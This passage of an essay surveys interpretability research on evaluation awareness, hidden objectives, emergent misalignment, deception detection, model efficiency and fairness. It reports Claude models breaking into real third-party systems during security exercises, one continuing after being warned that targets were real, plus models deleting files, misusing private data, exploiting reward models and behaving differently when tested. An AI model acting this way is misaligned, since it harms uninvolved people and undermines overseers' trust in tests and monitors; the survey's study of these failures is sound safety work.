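Anthropic's main check was to subtract ten randomly chosen features at the same strength as the suspicious ones. This reduced talk of tests by less and produced no misaligned actions, so random disturbances don't have the same effect. However, the researchers matched the strength only to the suspicious features. They scaled the directions from prompt pairs separately, so the check is less convincing for those directions, which supposedly worked best.

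It is also somewhat reassuring that the steered model committed no financial crimes, since it should have committed some if the steering had simply weakened its scruples. The prompt pairs contain nothing about good or bad conduct, which makes it less likely that the directions contained ethics as well as suspicion, though Anthropic could not exclude this. However, the steered model deleted the files without reasoning about it in writing, which is unusual, and Anthropic accepts that the steering may have dulled its reasoning. In another scenario, the steered model wrote that using private data broke the rules and then used it anyway, so in that case it had not lost track of the rules.

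Random directions cannot settle a further problem, which is that suspicion is also useful outside tests. An assistant that receives a forged email from its "manager" should notice that something is wrong, and a model without its feature for fake or suspicious content may be more gullible than the one people use. In longer simulated conversations, the additional misbehaviour was mostly going along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios, as one would expect from a gullible model.

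A cleaner check uses a model that researchers have trained to act differently when it detects a test, so they already know how it behaves otherwise. Hua describes this kind of training in *Tim Hua's Shortform*. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), he and his colleagues trained a model to add type hints, which are optional annotations, to its Python code mainly in tests. When they steered it with a direction taken from the model before this training, it wrote code as it would in ordinary use, even when there was an obvious sign of a test. So steering can recover a real difference in behaviour. But type hints have no moral significance, and the experiment cannot show that the 8% was also real.

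### Putting suspicion into words

Anthropic has since developed a more direct way to look for suspicion that a model doesn't put in writing. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Both get a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

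During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions pointed to cases in which the model took a situation for a test but did not mention this in its output. The training does not reward descriptions for being true, and a language model can easily produce a plausible story about a list of numbers, so the researchers checked their cases with other methods, such as varying the prompt.

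A model's internal representations may matter less than how much they affect its behaviour. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, but that the distinction has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

### A planted objective

It is hard to tell whether an audit of a real model has worked, because nobody knows what it should have found. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by deliberately giving a model an objective. They first taught it about supposed errors in the reward models that score a language model's answers during training, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of these errors. It also began to exploit others that it had been taught about but not trained to exploit, so it had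 apparently learned the general aim of getting high scores from the reward model.

Four teams who did not know this then examined the model for anything worrying. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to draw out odd behaviour. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

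This shows that an audit can uncover an objective the auditors did not know about, but it does not show that they needed to look inside the model. The team that failed lacked both the model's weights and its training data, which included documents describing the errors the model had learned to exploit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues provide better evidence. They had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, and agents that could read descriptions of its activations did better than those with other tools. Some succeeded even without the training data. This matters because a bad tendency that arises by accident will not usually come with documents describing it.

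### A feature behind broad misbehaviour

In early 2025, researchers found that a model trained to write insecure code could also become malicious in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) looked for the cause by using a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after such training.

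Several features had become more active in the misaligned model, and the most important of them responds to text written in the voice of morally dubious characters. Steering a normal model towards this feature made it give malicious answers, and steering the misaligned model away from it improved its behaviour. The feature's activity also helped predict which models would be misaligned. A plausible reading is that training on bad code strengthens a general representation of a bad character, which the model had learned from ordinary text, and that this representation then affects everything else the model writes.

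Ordinary questions had already revealed the misbehaviour, so in this case studying the model's insides mainly explained why narrow training had such broad effects. It also gave developers a signal they can watch during training. A few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to restore the model, so the repair did not depend on the internal findings.

### Did the model know that the target was real?

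Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. The fault lay largely with the exercise if the models believed these systems were part of it, but with the models if they realised the systems were real and carried on anyway.

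The evidence suggests that one of them, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, made a mistake. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model considered the possibility of an uninvolved third party in only 1% of its blocks of reasoning. When Anthropic questioned the model later, it answered 79% of the time that the target had been built for the exercise, and 21% of the time that the target was a real machine but still part of the exercise. Both findings rely on what the model wrote, which may leave out what influenced it. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the company also replayed parts of the transcripts and analysed the models' activations.

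Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a second case, in which Claude Mythos 5 took actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of AISI's own security tests. AISI later tried telling the model repeatedly that its targets were real people with no part in the test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model often acknowledged the possible harm and went on, and that its reasoning frequently treated real targets as simulated. When Anthropic replayed one run from a point before the most serious action, Mythos 5 began the same action in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

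The replays are firm evidence that Mythos 5 had this tendency and that not every model would have acted the same way in its place. AISI's warnings make simple ignorance an unlikely explanation. The motive is less certain. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) partly blames the incidents on motivated reasoning, which would mean that the model concluded "this is a simulation" because that allowed it to continue. The model's text alone can't show whether this belief was sincere or just convenient. Activations could help if they showed the model representing a target as real while it wrote the opposite, and Lindsey considers such questions well suited to interpretability. But a model may represent both possibilities at once, in which case there may be no simple answer to whether it "knew".

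Newer models behaved better in the same situations. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models recognising the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

### Could anyone rely on this to find deception?

In his 2025 essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued against the hope that researchers could one day look inside a model and certify that it was not deceiving them. He told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that he saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

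His case rests largely on the difference between finding something and showing that it is absent. A feature for deception would be evidence of deception, but failing to find one proves little while the tools miss so much of what a model computes. Nanda, Engels and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of going away. They also point to self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate for one that researchers have disabled, which can make an important part look unimportant. A detector that recognises only open admissions, such as "I should lie now", would do very well on a benchmark full of them but miss a model that deceives more carefully.

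Nanda still recommends interpretability as one layer of defence among several, although neither it nor any other method offers a guarantee. Suppose that tests catch 70 of 100 deceptive models and a probe on the activations catches 60. If their mistakes are independent, the probe catches 18 of the 30 that the tests missed, and only 12 get through. If the probe misses every model that the tests miss, all 30 get through. A second check also adds false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 5% of honest models, again independently, the two together flag nearly 10%.

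The value of an imperfect probe depends heavily on whether it fails in the same cases as the tests. There is some reason to hope it doesn't, because a model that has learned to produce reassuring text has not necessarily learned to produce reassuring activations. That hope is weaker if developers trained the probe on examples the tests had already caught, and weaker still if they trained the model to pass the probe. It may also help if the people doing the checking are independent of one another. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that one of them, Goodfire, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor training.

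## Does understanding make models cheaper to build, run and check?

A company that offers a language model pays to train it, to run it for every word it processes or generates, and to check the results. Knowing how the model works could reduce each of these costs. But engineers also save money by trying many designs and keeping the best one. Researchers often work out only later why that design works, so we can credit a saving to understanding only if the understanding came first.

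### Why a model needs its first few words

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each attention head in a transformer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To process a new token, the head compares that token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, which gives each of them a score z. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

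weight of token i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

The head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the software stores them instead of computing them again.

This store can become enormous. Llama 2 7B, which Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers of width 4,096. Each layer stores a key and a value of 4,096 numbers per token, at two bytes per number:

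32 × 2 × 4,096 × 2 bytes = 524,288 bytes, or about 0.5 MB per token

A conversation of 2,048 tokens therefore needs about 1 GB, and a million tokens would need about 500 GB. The model's weights take up only about 14 GB.

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) found that a language model predicts text far worse when it stores only the most recent tokens, which is the obvious way to save memory. The paper measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama 2 13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it could use only the last 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it could use the first four tokens and the last 1,020.

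The first four tokens matter because of their position rather than their meaning, since replacing them with line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60. Xiao and colleagues traced this to softmax, which makes a head's attention weights add up to 1 even when no token is relevant. Models learn to put the surplus weight on the first tokens, which are visible from every later position and whose values add little to the output. Xiao and colleagues called these tokens attention sinks.

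Suppose the first token, the sink, has a score of 6 and 100 irrelevant tokens each have a score of 0. Since exp(6) is about 403 and exp(0) is 1, the sink gets 403/503, or 80%, of the weight, and the others share 20%. Without the sink, the 100 irrelevant tokens share all the weight, and the head adds five times as much irrelevant material to the model's computation. This happens in many heads at once.

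Models that kept the four sink tokens stayed stable over 4 million tokens. The only other method that worked acceptably recomputed the whole window for each new token, and keeping the sinks was up to 22.2 times faster. When the researchers joined a set of easy science questions into one long text, the largest Llama 2 chat model answered 91.37% correctly with the sinks kept and 0.12% with a plain window. But the method does not give a model a longer memory. If a user mentions an allergy and that message later falls outside the window, the model can no longer access it.

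In this case the researchers looked inside first. MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* describes how the work began during an internship at Meta in 2023, with the practical problem of long conversations. The plain window failed, plots of the attention weights showed the pattern, and the fix followed. Someone who had only tried keeping different tokens might have found the same fix, because perplexity jumped when the first tokens dropped out. But the explanation also suggested that models could be improved by giving them a sink on purpose. In 2025 OpenAI built one into its gpt-oss models by adding a learned number to the denominator of the softmax formula for each head. In the example above, that number would supply the 403, so no token would have to stay in memory to do it.

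### How current models save memory

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its models, describes the same kind of learned sink and cites Xiao and colleagues for it. It lists the sink among the design's "other details". The large savings come from merging the keys and values of several neighbouring tokens into one entry, reading only the entries that score highest for the current query, and storing most of the numbers at lower precision. With a million tokens, the model's store of keys and values is about 2% of the size a common design would need.

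*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a successor that also shares entries between layers and stores each number in four bits. It needs 890 bytes per token, or about 0.9 GB for a million tokens. The much smaller Llama 2 7B would need 500 GB for the same number of tokens. According to DeepSeek, its first model used 437 times as much per token as this one.

Not every developer uses a learned sink. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) kept the ordinary softmax formula in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, but they still had to plan for sinks. Nearly every query selected the same early block of text, so their software had to spread the work on that block over many parts of the chip.

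Qiu, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba found a better model design by comparing variants, then analysed why the best one worked. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) compares more than 30 ways of adding gates, which are learned multipliers that can turn a signal down. The best one, which acts on each head's output, lowered average perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76 in a model with 15 billion weights and added less than 2% to the running time. One reason it worked was that a head with nothing to contribute could now turn its output down, so it no longer needed a sink. The share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. Someone who already understood sinks could have predicted that such a gate would help.

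### Removing attention heads

Removing parts a model can do without also makes it cheaper. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) studied an English-to-Russian translation system with 48 heads in the part that reads the English sentence. Removing 38 of them lowered the system's BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones on a scale of 0 to 100, by only 0.15.

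They had also studied what the heads do, and found that the most important ones often have roles that linguists would recognise. To prune the model, they gave each head a gate and trained further with a penalty on open gates, so the gates on the heads that contributed least closed first. The specialised heads were removed last. Knowing what the heads do explained this result, but the pruning didn't use that knowledge and would have worked just as well without it.

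In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), Paul Michel and colleagues estimated from gradients how much the loss would rise without each attention head, then removed the heads with the lowest estimates. They could remove about 20% of the heads from a translation model and 40% from the language model BERT with no noticeable harm.

Removing heads can save only so much. In a standard transformer layer, the attention heads hold about a third of the weights, so losing half the heads removes about a sixth. Methods that ignore heads and cut individual weights go further. The simplest removes the weights closest to zero. A method called SparseGPT, which Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh published in 2023, estimates how much each removal will change a layer's output and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. It removed half the weights of a model with 175 billion in under five hours,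 with little loss of accuracy. (The zeros are scattered, however, and only some hardware can skip them.)

A third method, Wanda, scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input. A weight of 0.1 on an input of about 50 scores 5, while a weight of 1 on an input of about 0.2 scores 0.2, so Wanda keeps the smaller weight. According to *Magnitude Profile Pruning* (2026), Wanda performs competitively without adjusting the remaining weights. It uses activations, but nobody has to know what they represent.

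More recent work gives interpretability a slightly larger role. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that masks one head at a time, measures how much worse the model does on a task, and uses the results to decide which weights to cut. It reports that scores like Wanda's can be unreliable for problems with several steps, because a small weight may be essential to a circuit. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) uses knowledge of a mechanism, the attention sink, to choose what to cut. A head that sends nearly all its attention to the start of the text is probably doing little, so it is a good candidate for removal, although the starting token itself has to stay. Both methods still depend on measuring how well the pruned model performs.

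### Designing models that can look things up

Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation. Some designs need less computation because they summarise the text so far in a memory of fixed size. For years these designs were worse than transformers at predicting text, and research on how transformers recall information helped to show why.

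In 2021 and 2022, researchers at Anthropic described a circuit called an induction head, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text. When a story introduces Marta Kowalczyk and later mentions "Marta" again, one attention head has already marked "Kowalczyk" as the word that followed "Marta". A second head finds that mark and raises the probability of "Kowalczyk" as the next word.

Designers of cheaper models tested this ability with a small exercise. The model reads a list of pairs, such as "a 4, b 7, c 2", and then has to complete "b". In 2022 Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used such exercises to find out what the cheaper designs lacked, and built a new design, H3, that added it. In *Zoology* (2023), Simran Arora, Sabri Eyuboglu and colleagues showed how much recall matters for ordinary text. They trained 17 models and found that the best of the cheaper designs were up to 2.1 points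 of perplexity worse than transformers. Tokens that require recall accounted for 82% of the gap. On these tokens, a transformer with 70 million weights did better than a cheaper model with 1.4 billion. Adding attention only where recall needed it closed 97.4% of the gap.

The problem of recall also led to better fixed-size memories. Linear attention, a simple version, stores a key-value pair by adding the value to whatever is already stored under the key. If a meeting is first listed in room 3 and later moved to room 5, the memory adds the two numbers and returns 8. The delta rule subtracts the old value before adding the new one, so the memory returns 5.

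Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion weights, uses a refined form of this rule. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) describes its design. Of the model's 93 layers, 69 have a fixed-size memory and the other 24 use full attention, which needs more storage as the text gets longer.

Interpretability deserves some credit for these savings. It gave designers a specific ability to aim for and a test that takes minutes on a tiny model, whereas comparing full-sized models takes weeks. But *Zoology* found the gap by sorting the models' predictions by type of token, which is behavioural testing, and the delta rule is decades older than transformers. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, tried several ratios of lower-compute layers to full-attention layers before choosing about three to one.

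### Carrying settings from a small model to a large one

Engineers must choose some settings before training starts. The most important is the learning rate, η, which controls how far the weights move at each step. Training is slow if the rate is too low and may fail if it is too high. Trying ten values on a small model is cheap, but the best value for a small model is usually wrong for a large one, and trying ten values on the largest models would cost far too much.

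The reason is that Adam, a common training algorithm, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, however wide the layer is. A neuron with n inputs of size about 1 adds up n such changes, which tend to push the sum in the same direction, so the sum shifts by about n times the learning rate. With 256 inputs and a learning rate of 0.004, the shift is about 1. With 4,096 inputs and the same learning rate, it would be about 16, enough to disrupt everything the neuron feeds into. Dividing the learning rate by 16, to 0.00025, brings the shift back to about 1.

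Other settings need different rules. For example, the random weights at the start of training partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of the width. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues worked out a complete set of such rules in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). They tuned the settings on a model with 40 million weights and transferred them to one with 6.7 billion, which outperformed the published results for the GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7% as much computation as training the large model once.

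In this case the theory came before the saving. Developers can instead find the best learning rate for several small models, draw a curve through the results and extend it to the large one, as DeepSeek did for its first language model in 2024. They can therefore manage without the theory, but they need more trial runs and can't explain the shape of the curve. Even Simon and colleagues, who expect a full theory of learning, admit that theory plays little part in the daily practice of training networks. This kind of understanding also reveals nothing about what the finished model has learned, because the rule for the learning rate is the same whether the model is trained on poetry or DNA.

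### What a probe costs

Looking inside a model saves the largest share of computation when checking it. To screen every conversation for dangerous requests, a developer can have a second model read them all. For each token, a monitor with 7 billion weights does about 7 billion multiplications. A linear probe on one layer of the main model, with a width of 4,096, does 4,096, which is about 1.7 million times fewer. The probe uses activations the main model has already computed, while even a very small monitor has to process the text from the beginning.

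A cheap check is worth using only if it is accurate enough. In January 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that probes trained on short texts tend to fail on long ones, which users of a real system can easily send. New designs and more varied training examples made the probes more reliable. The best results for the money came from having a probe screen everything and a language model examine only the doubtful cases. If the probe passes 95% of conversations, the language model reads only the other 5%, and the cost falls almost in proportion. Google now uses such probes in Gemini.

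Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*, also from January 2026, describes a similar system. It combines probes with separate classifiers and sends only suspicious exchanges to the stage that needs more compute. The system uses about a fortieth of the compute needed to run the company's strong classifier on every exchange, and it refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Some of that saving comes from checking in two stages, which would also work with a small text classifier as the first stage, but a probe lets that stage run with almost no compute.

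Neither company had to understand how its model represents danger, because a probe needs only labelled examples and access to the activations. These savings are therefore a much stronger argument for looking inside a model than for understanding it.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Some checks are expensive because the failure they look for is rare. If a tester samples 2,000 answers and finds nothing wrong, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 670, or as low as one in a million. This difference matters a lot for a popular model because it produces so many answers.

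Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, used a second version of the model in which the failure is common. They studied how often Qwen 3 4B, a small model from Alibaba, complies with harmful requests. The second version was the same model with the direction that represents refusal removed, so it complied much more readily. Before choosing a token, a language model gives every candidate a score, called a logit. Pernice and Aranguri mixed the scores of the two versions:

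mixed score = α × original score + (1 − α) × altered score

At α = 0 the mixture behaves like the altered model, and at α = 1 like the original. They found that the logarithm of the compliance rate falls in roughly a straight line as α rises, once the rate is below 50%. Suppose a mixture complies 10% of the time at α = 0.7, 1% at 0.8 and 0.1% at 0.9. Extending the line gives 0.01% at α = 1, or 1 in 10,000. Measuring the 10% and 1% rates takes only a few hundred answers, but measuring the 0.01% rate directly would take tens of thousands.

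They tested the method on harmful requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100. The method had to identify the requests with which the model complied at least once in 100,000 attempts. It matched ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and beat importance sampling, the best earlier method. The test measures how well the method ranks requests by risk, which is easier than estimating each rate accurately.

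The straight line is an observation about this pair of models, with no theory behind it, and may not hold elsewhere. A commenter on the post also pointed out that the altered model may fail in different ways from the original. Suppose the original calls users a "numbskull" once in a million answers and a "buffoon" ten times in a million, while the altered model uses "numbskull" constantly and "buffoon" hardly ever. Mixing the two models makes only "numbskull" more common, so the estimate misses "buffoon" and comes to about a tenth of the true rate.

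*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses a similar approach to test whether extra training on secure examples makes faulty output rarer. The estimate in its opening example needed 4,096 sampled answers, about 87 times fewer than direct measurement, but its accuracy was partly luck, according to the paper.

The refusal direction is the only part of Pernice and Aranguri's method that comes from interpretability, and the rest is statistics. They say that a version of the model with less safety training could replace the refusal direction, and developers usually have one already.

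### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, would not have expected insight to contribute much. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that researchers repeatedly build their understanding of a problem into their programs, which helps for a while and then holds them back. He said that methods that use more computing power, through search and learning, eventually work better. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

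Much of the recent progress on efficiency fits his argument. Alibaba's gate performed best in a comparison of more than 30 variants. DeepSeek's engineers knew that rebuilding part of V4.1-Flash's memory exactly would mean reprocessing 40 attention windows of text, one for each of the model's layers. They tried reprocessing only one window and found that the model did almost as well. Even probes can benefit from search, since the Google DeepMind team had early success using an AI system to look for better probe designs. As experiments get cheaper, it becomes easier to find a good design without knowing why it is good.

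But Sutton was objecting specifically to programming in what people know about chess or speech. Knowing that softmax forces a head to put its attention somewhere is knowledge about the learning machine itself, and engineers used it to let the machine handle longer texts. The rules for learning rates likewise help developers train larger models. Sutton's argument gives no reason to avoid such insights, though it does suggest that they have to compete with trial and error, which is often quick and can succeed without an explanation.

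So far, trial and error has produced most of the savings. DeepSeek attributes its 437-fold reduction in memory to compression, sharing between layers and lower precision, none of which required anyone to know what the model had learned. Interpretability research led to the learned sink, part of the work on recall and a few recent pruning methods. It accounts for a much larger share of the savings in monitoring, where probes make it affordable to screen every conversation.

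## Does understanding make models fairer?

Fairness is hard to measure because people disagree about what makes a model fair. Those who hope that interpretability will help usually have one of three aims: to find out whether a model treats some groups worse than others, to stop it from doing so, or to give someone it has turned down a true reason. Progress on one aim may not help with the others. For example, a bank can prove that its model rejects more women than men and still be unable to tell any particular woman why the model rejected her.

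Equal treatment also has several definitions. *Equal selection rates* means that the model selects the same share of each group, for example 30% of male and 30% of female job applicants. *Equal error rates* means that, among people who deserve the same answer, the model is wrong equally often in each group. For example, it rejects the same share of qualified men as of qualified women, and accepts the same share of unqualified men as of unqualified women. These definitions can conflict. If 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are qualified, a model that never makes a mistake has equal error rates but selects 60% of the men and 40% of the women. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, warn that insisting on equal selection rates can cause problems in medicine, because a model may then have to ignore relevant clinical facts that are associated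 with race.

### Measuring bias from outside

People can compare a model's selection rates or error rates across groups without looking inside it. They need only records of its decisions, what happened afterwards, and which group each person belongs to. Companies often lack the group records. A 2026 amendment to the European Union's AI Act, published on EUR-Lex, lets developers use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, isn't good enough. They must delete the sensitive data afterwards.

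Researchers can test whether group membership itself affects a decision by borrowing a method from studies of employers. In a 2003 study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented CVs under names common among either white or Black Americans. The CVs with white-sounding names got about 50% more calls. The same experiment is much easier with a language model, because researchers can give it one CV under any number of names.

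*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) tests medical advice by varying the patient's race and sex while keeping every other word of the case the same. In some versions only the patient's name suggests a race, in case a model shows more bias when race is implied than when it is stated. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) reports that language models have stable sex biases, which differ from model to model. When the models could decline to state a patient's sex, they stated it less often, but differences in their diagnoses remained.

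Tests like these can show that a model is biased and by how much, if the testers know which groups to compare. Looking inside the model can also show how group membership comes to affect the decision.

### Tracing the route

Jesse Vig and colleagues developed an early way to do this in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), using the language model GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gives "she" a higher probability than "he". If "man" replaces "nurse", "he" becomes more likely. To find which parts of the network are responsible, the researchers reran the nurse sentence but set one neuron or attention head to the activation it had in the man sentence. If, for example, "she" was originally four times as likely as "he" and changing one head makes it only twice as likely, some of the effect of the word "nurse" must pass through that head.

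The effects were concentrated in a small part of the network, and larger models showed larger effects. The survey *Gender Bias in Transformer Models* (2023) adds that some components strengthened or suppressed the effects of others. Removing a component may therefore change the bias by more or less than its measured effect.

Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, applied a similar method to OLMo, an open model with 7 billion weights. When they asked it to invent patients with multiple sclerosis, 94% were women, compared with about 76% of actual patients in the United States. They took the model's activations for the word "Male" in "The patient is Male" and inserted them at the name of the disease, in a single middle layer. When they doubled the strength of the inserted activations, every invented patient was a man,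 and the quality of the text hardly changed.

Activations for the word "prostate" worked too. They also changed "she" to "he" (or "his") in 25 of 26 sentences about nurses, secretaries and other workers, so the model seems to use much the same representation of gender in medicine and elsewhere. The representation of race was more spread out. Changing it worked best when the researchers altered several layers at once, but was still less reliable than changing gender.

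In this case, counting the invented patients had already revealed the exaggeration. Ahsan and Wallace's later study is a better example of how a model's insides can suggest a bias to test for. They ran hospital discharge notes through two Gemma 2 models and trained a probe to predict patients' race from sparse autoencoder features. Only 4.3% of the notes mention race. In both models, the most useful feature responded to "African American", as one would expect. In the smaller model, it also responded to some conditions that are more common among Black patients, but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

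This led the researchers to ask whether the models associate Black patients with violence. They strengthened the feature while the models read 500 summaries of hospital stays and answered whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. None of the models' written explanations mentioned race.

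These figures probably overstate the bias in ordinary use. The feature also responds to prison and cocaine, so strengthening it may add those ideas along with race. Ahsan and Wallace also chose the strength partly by how many "yes" answers it produced. Writing "African American" or "white" into the same summary, as they did for other tasks, is a more realistic test of how much a patient's race matters.

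### Erasing a direction

If a model represents race or gender as a direction in its activations, researchers can try to remove that direction. Let h be a list of activations and u a direction of length 1. The product h·u, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results, measures how far h extends along u. Subtracting that amount of u leaves nothing along it. For h = (2, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8):

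h·u = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2

h − 2u = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6)

The dot product of the new activations with u is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. If u distinguishes men from women, no later part of the network can use that direction to tell them apart.

However, zero may be an unusual value for the model, and later layers may handle it poorly. A gentler method sets everyone's value along u to the midpoint between the group averages. If men's activations average 2 along u and women's average 4, the midpoint is 3, and h becomes (2.6, 1.8). Men and women then have the same value along u, and it is one that later layers normally receive.

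### Hiring with realistic details

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) applied the midpoint method to models that screen job applicants. The models read real CVs, with names changed to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and decided whom to interview. Each prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. In a simple version of the task, the instructions worked, and the four open models selected Black and white candidates for interviews at rates less than 2 percentage points apart.

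The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Adding details about Meta increased Mistral Small's gap from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no". Asking for reasoning before the answer removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates.

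The gaps always favoured Black candidates over white ones, and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's page caused them, but deleting it made little difference, so the cause remains unknown. Reading the models' reasoning did not help either. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

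To find the directions for race and gender, Karvonen and Marks averaged activations over short invented scenarios from an earlier study and subtracted one group's average from the other's. They then moved the activations to the midpoint in every layer and at every token while the open models read the CVs. This reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. The cost, measured by MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, varied a good deal:

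| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% |

Setting the directions to zero instead left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. Other researchers have had less success with similar edits. Karvonen and Marks cite a study in which Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan reduced racial bias by about half, but their edit generalized poorly to differently worded prompts.

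The experiment compares the edit with instructions, but an employer could also delete the names, or run each CV under several names and average the results. Averaging would stop the applicant's name from affecting the result in any model, including commercial ones whose activations the employer cannot access. The edit may therefore be unnecessary if the aim is only to remove bias based on names.

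The edit is more useful for cues that an employer can't delete without losing other information. When Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network, the models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The same edit largely removed this preference, although the researchers had found its directions without using any colleges. Deleting the college would also have hidden any information it gives about a candidate's education.

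Like the probes that screen conversations, the edit required little understanding of how the models reach their decisions.

### Professors and nurses

Samuel Marks had earlier worked on a method that depends much more on understanding. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), he, Can Rager and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations of a small language model to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. They trained it only on male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted profession perfectly. On a balanced test set, the classifier got the profession right 62% of the time, but its answers matched the person's gender 87% of the time.

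The researchers identified the 67 sparse autoencoder features that most influenced the classifier. One of them read the text that activated each feature and judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, for example because they responded to language associated with women. Removing those 55 raised the classifier's accuracy in predicting profession to 88.5%. Retraining the classifier without them raised accuracy to 93%, matching that of a classifier trained on balanced data. Removing random features made no difference.

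This is one of the clearest cases in which understanding made a model fairer. The method worked because a person could tell what the features meant, and it didn't require biographies of female professors or male nurses, the obvious remedy. But the model was tiny, the bias was extreme, and the researchers knew that the problem was gender.

Ahsan and Wallace had mixed results on medical tasks. When they asked the smaller Gemma model to invent patients who abuse cocaine, 88% were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and ablating the race feature to 46%. Ablation was less successful when the models judged real patients' notes, and Ahsan and Wallace leave open whether it is any better there than careful prompting.

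### Proxies that survive erasure

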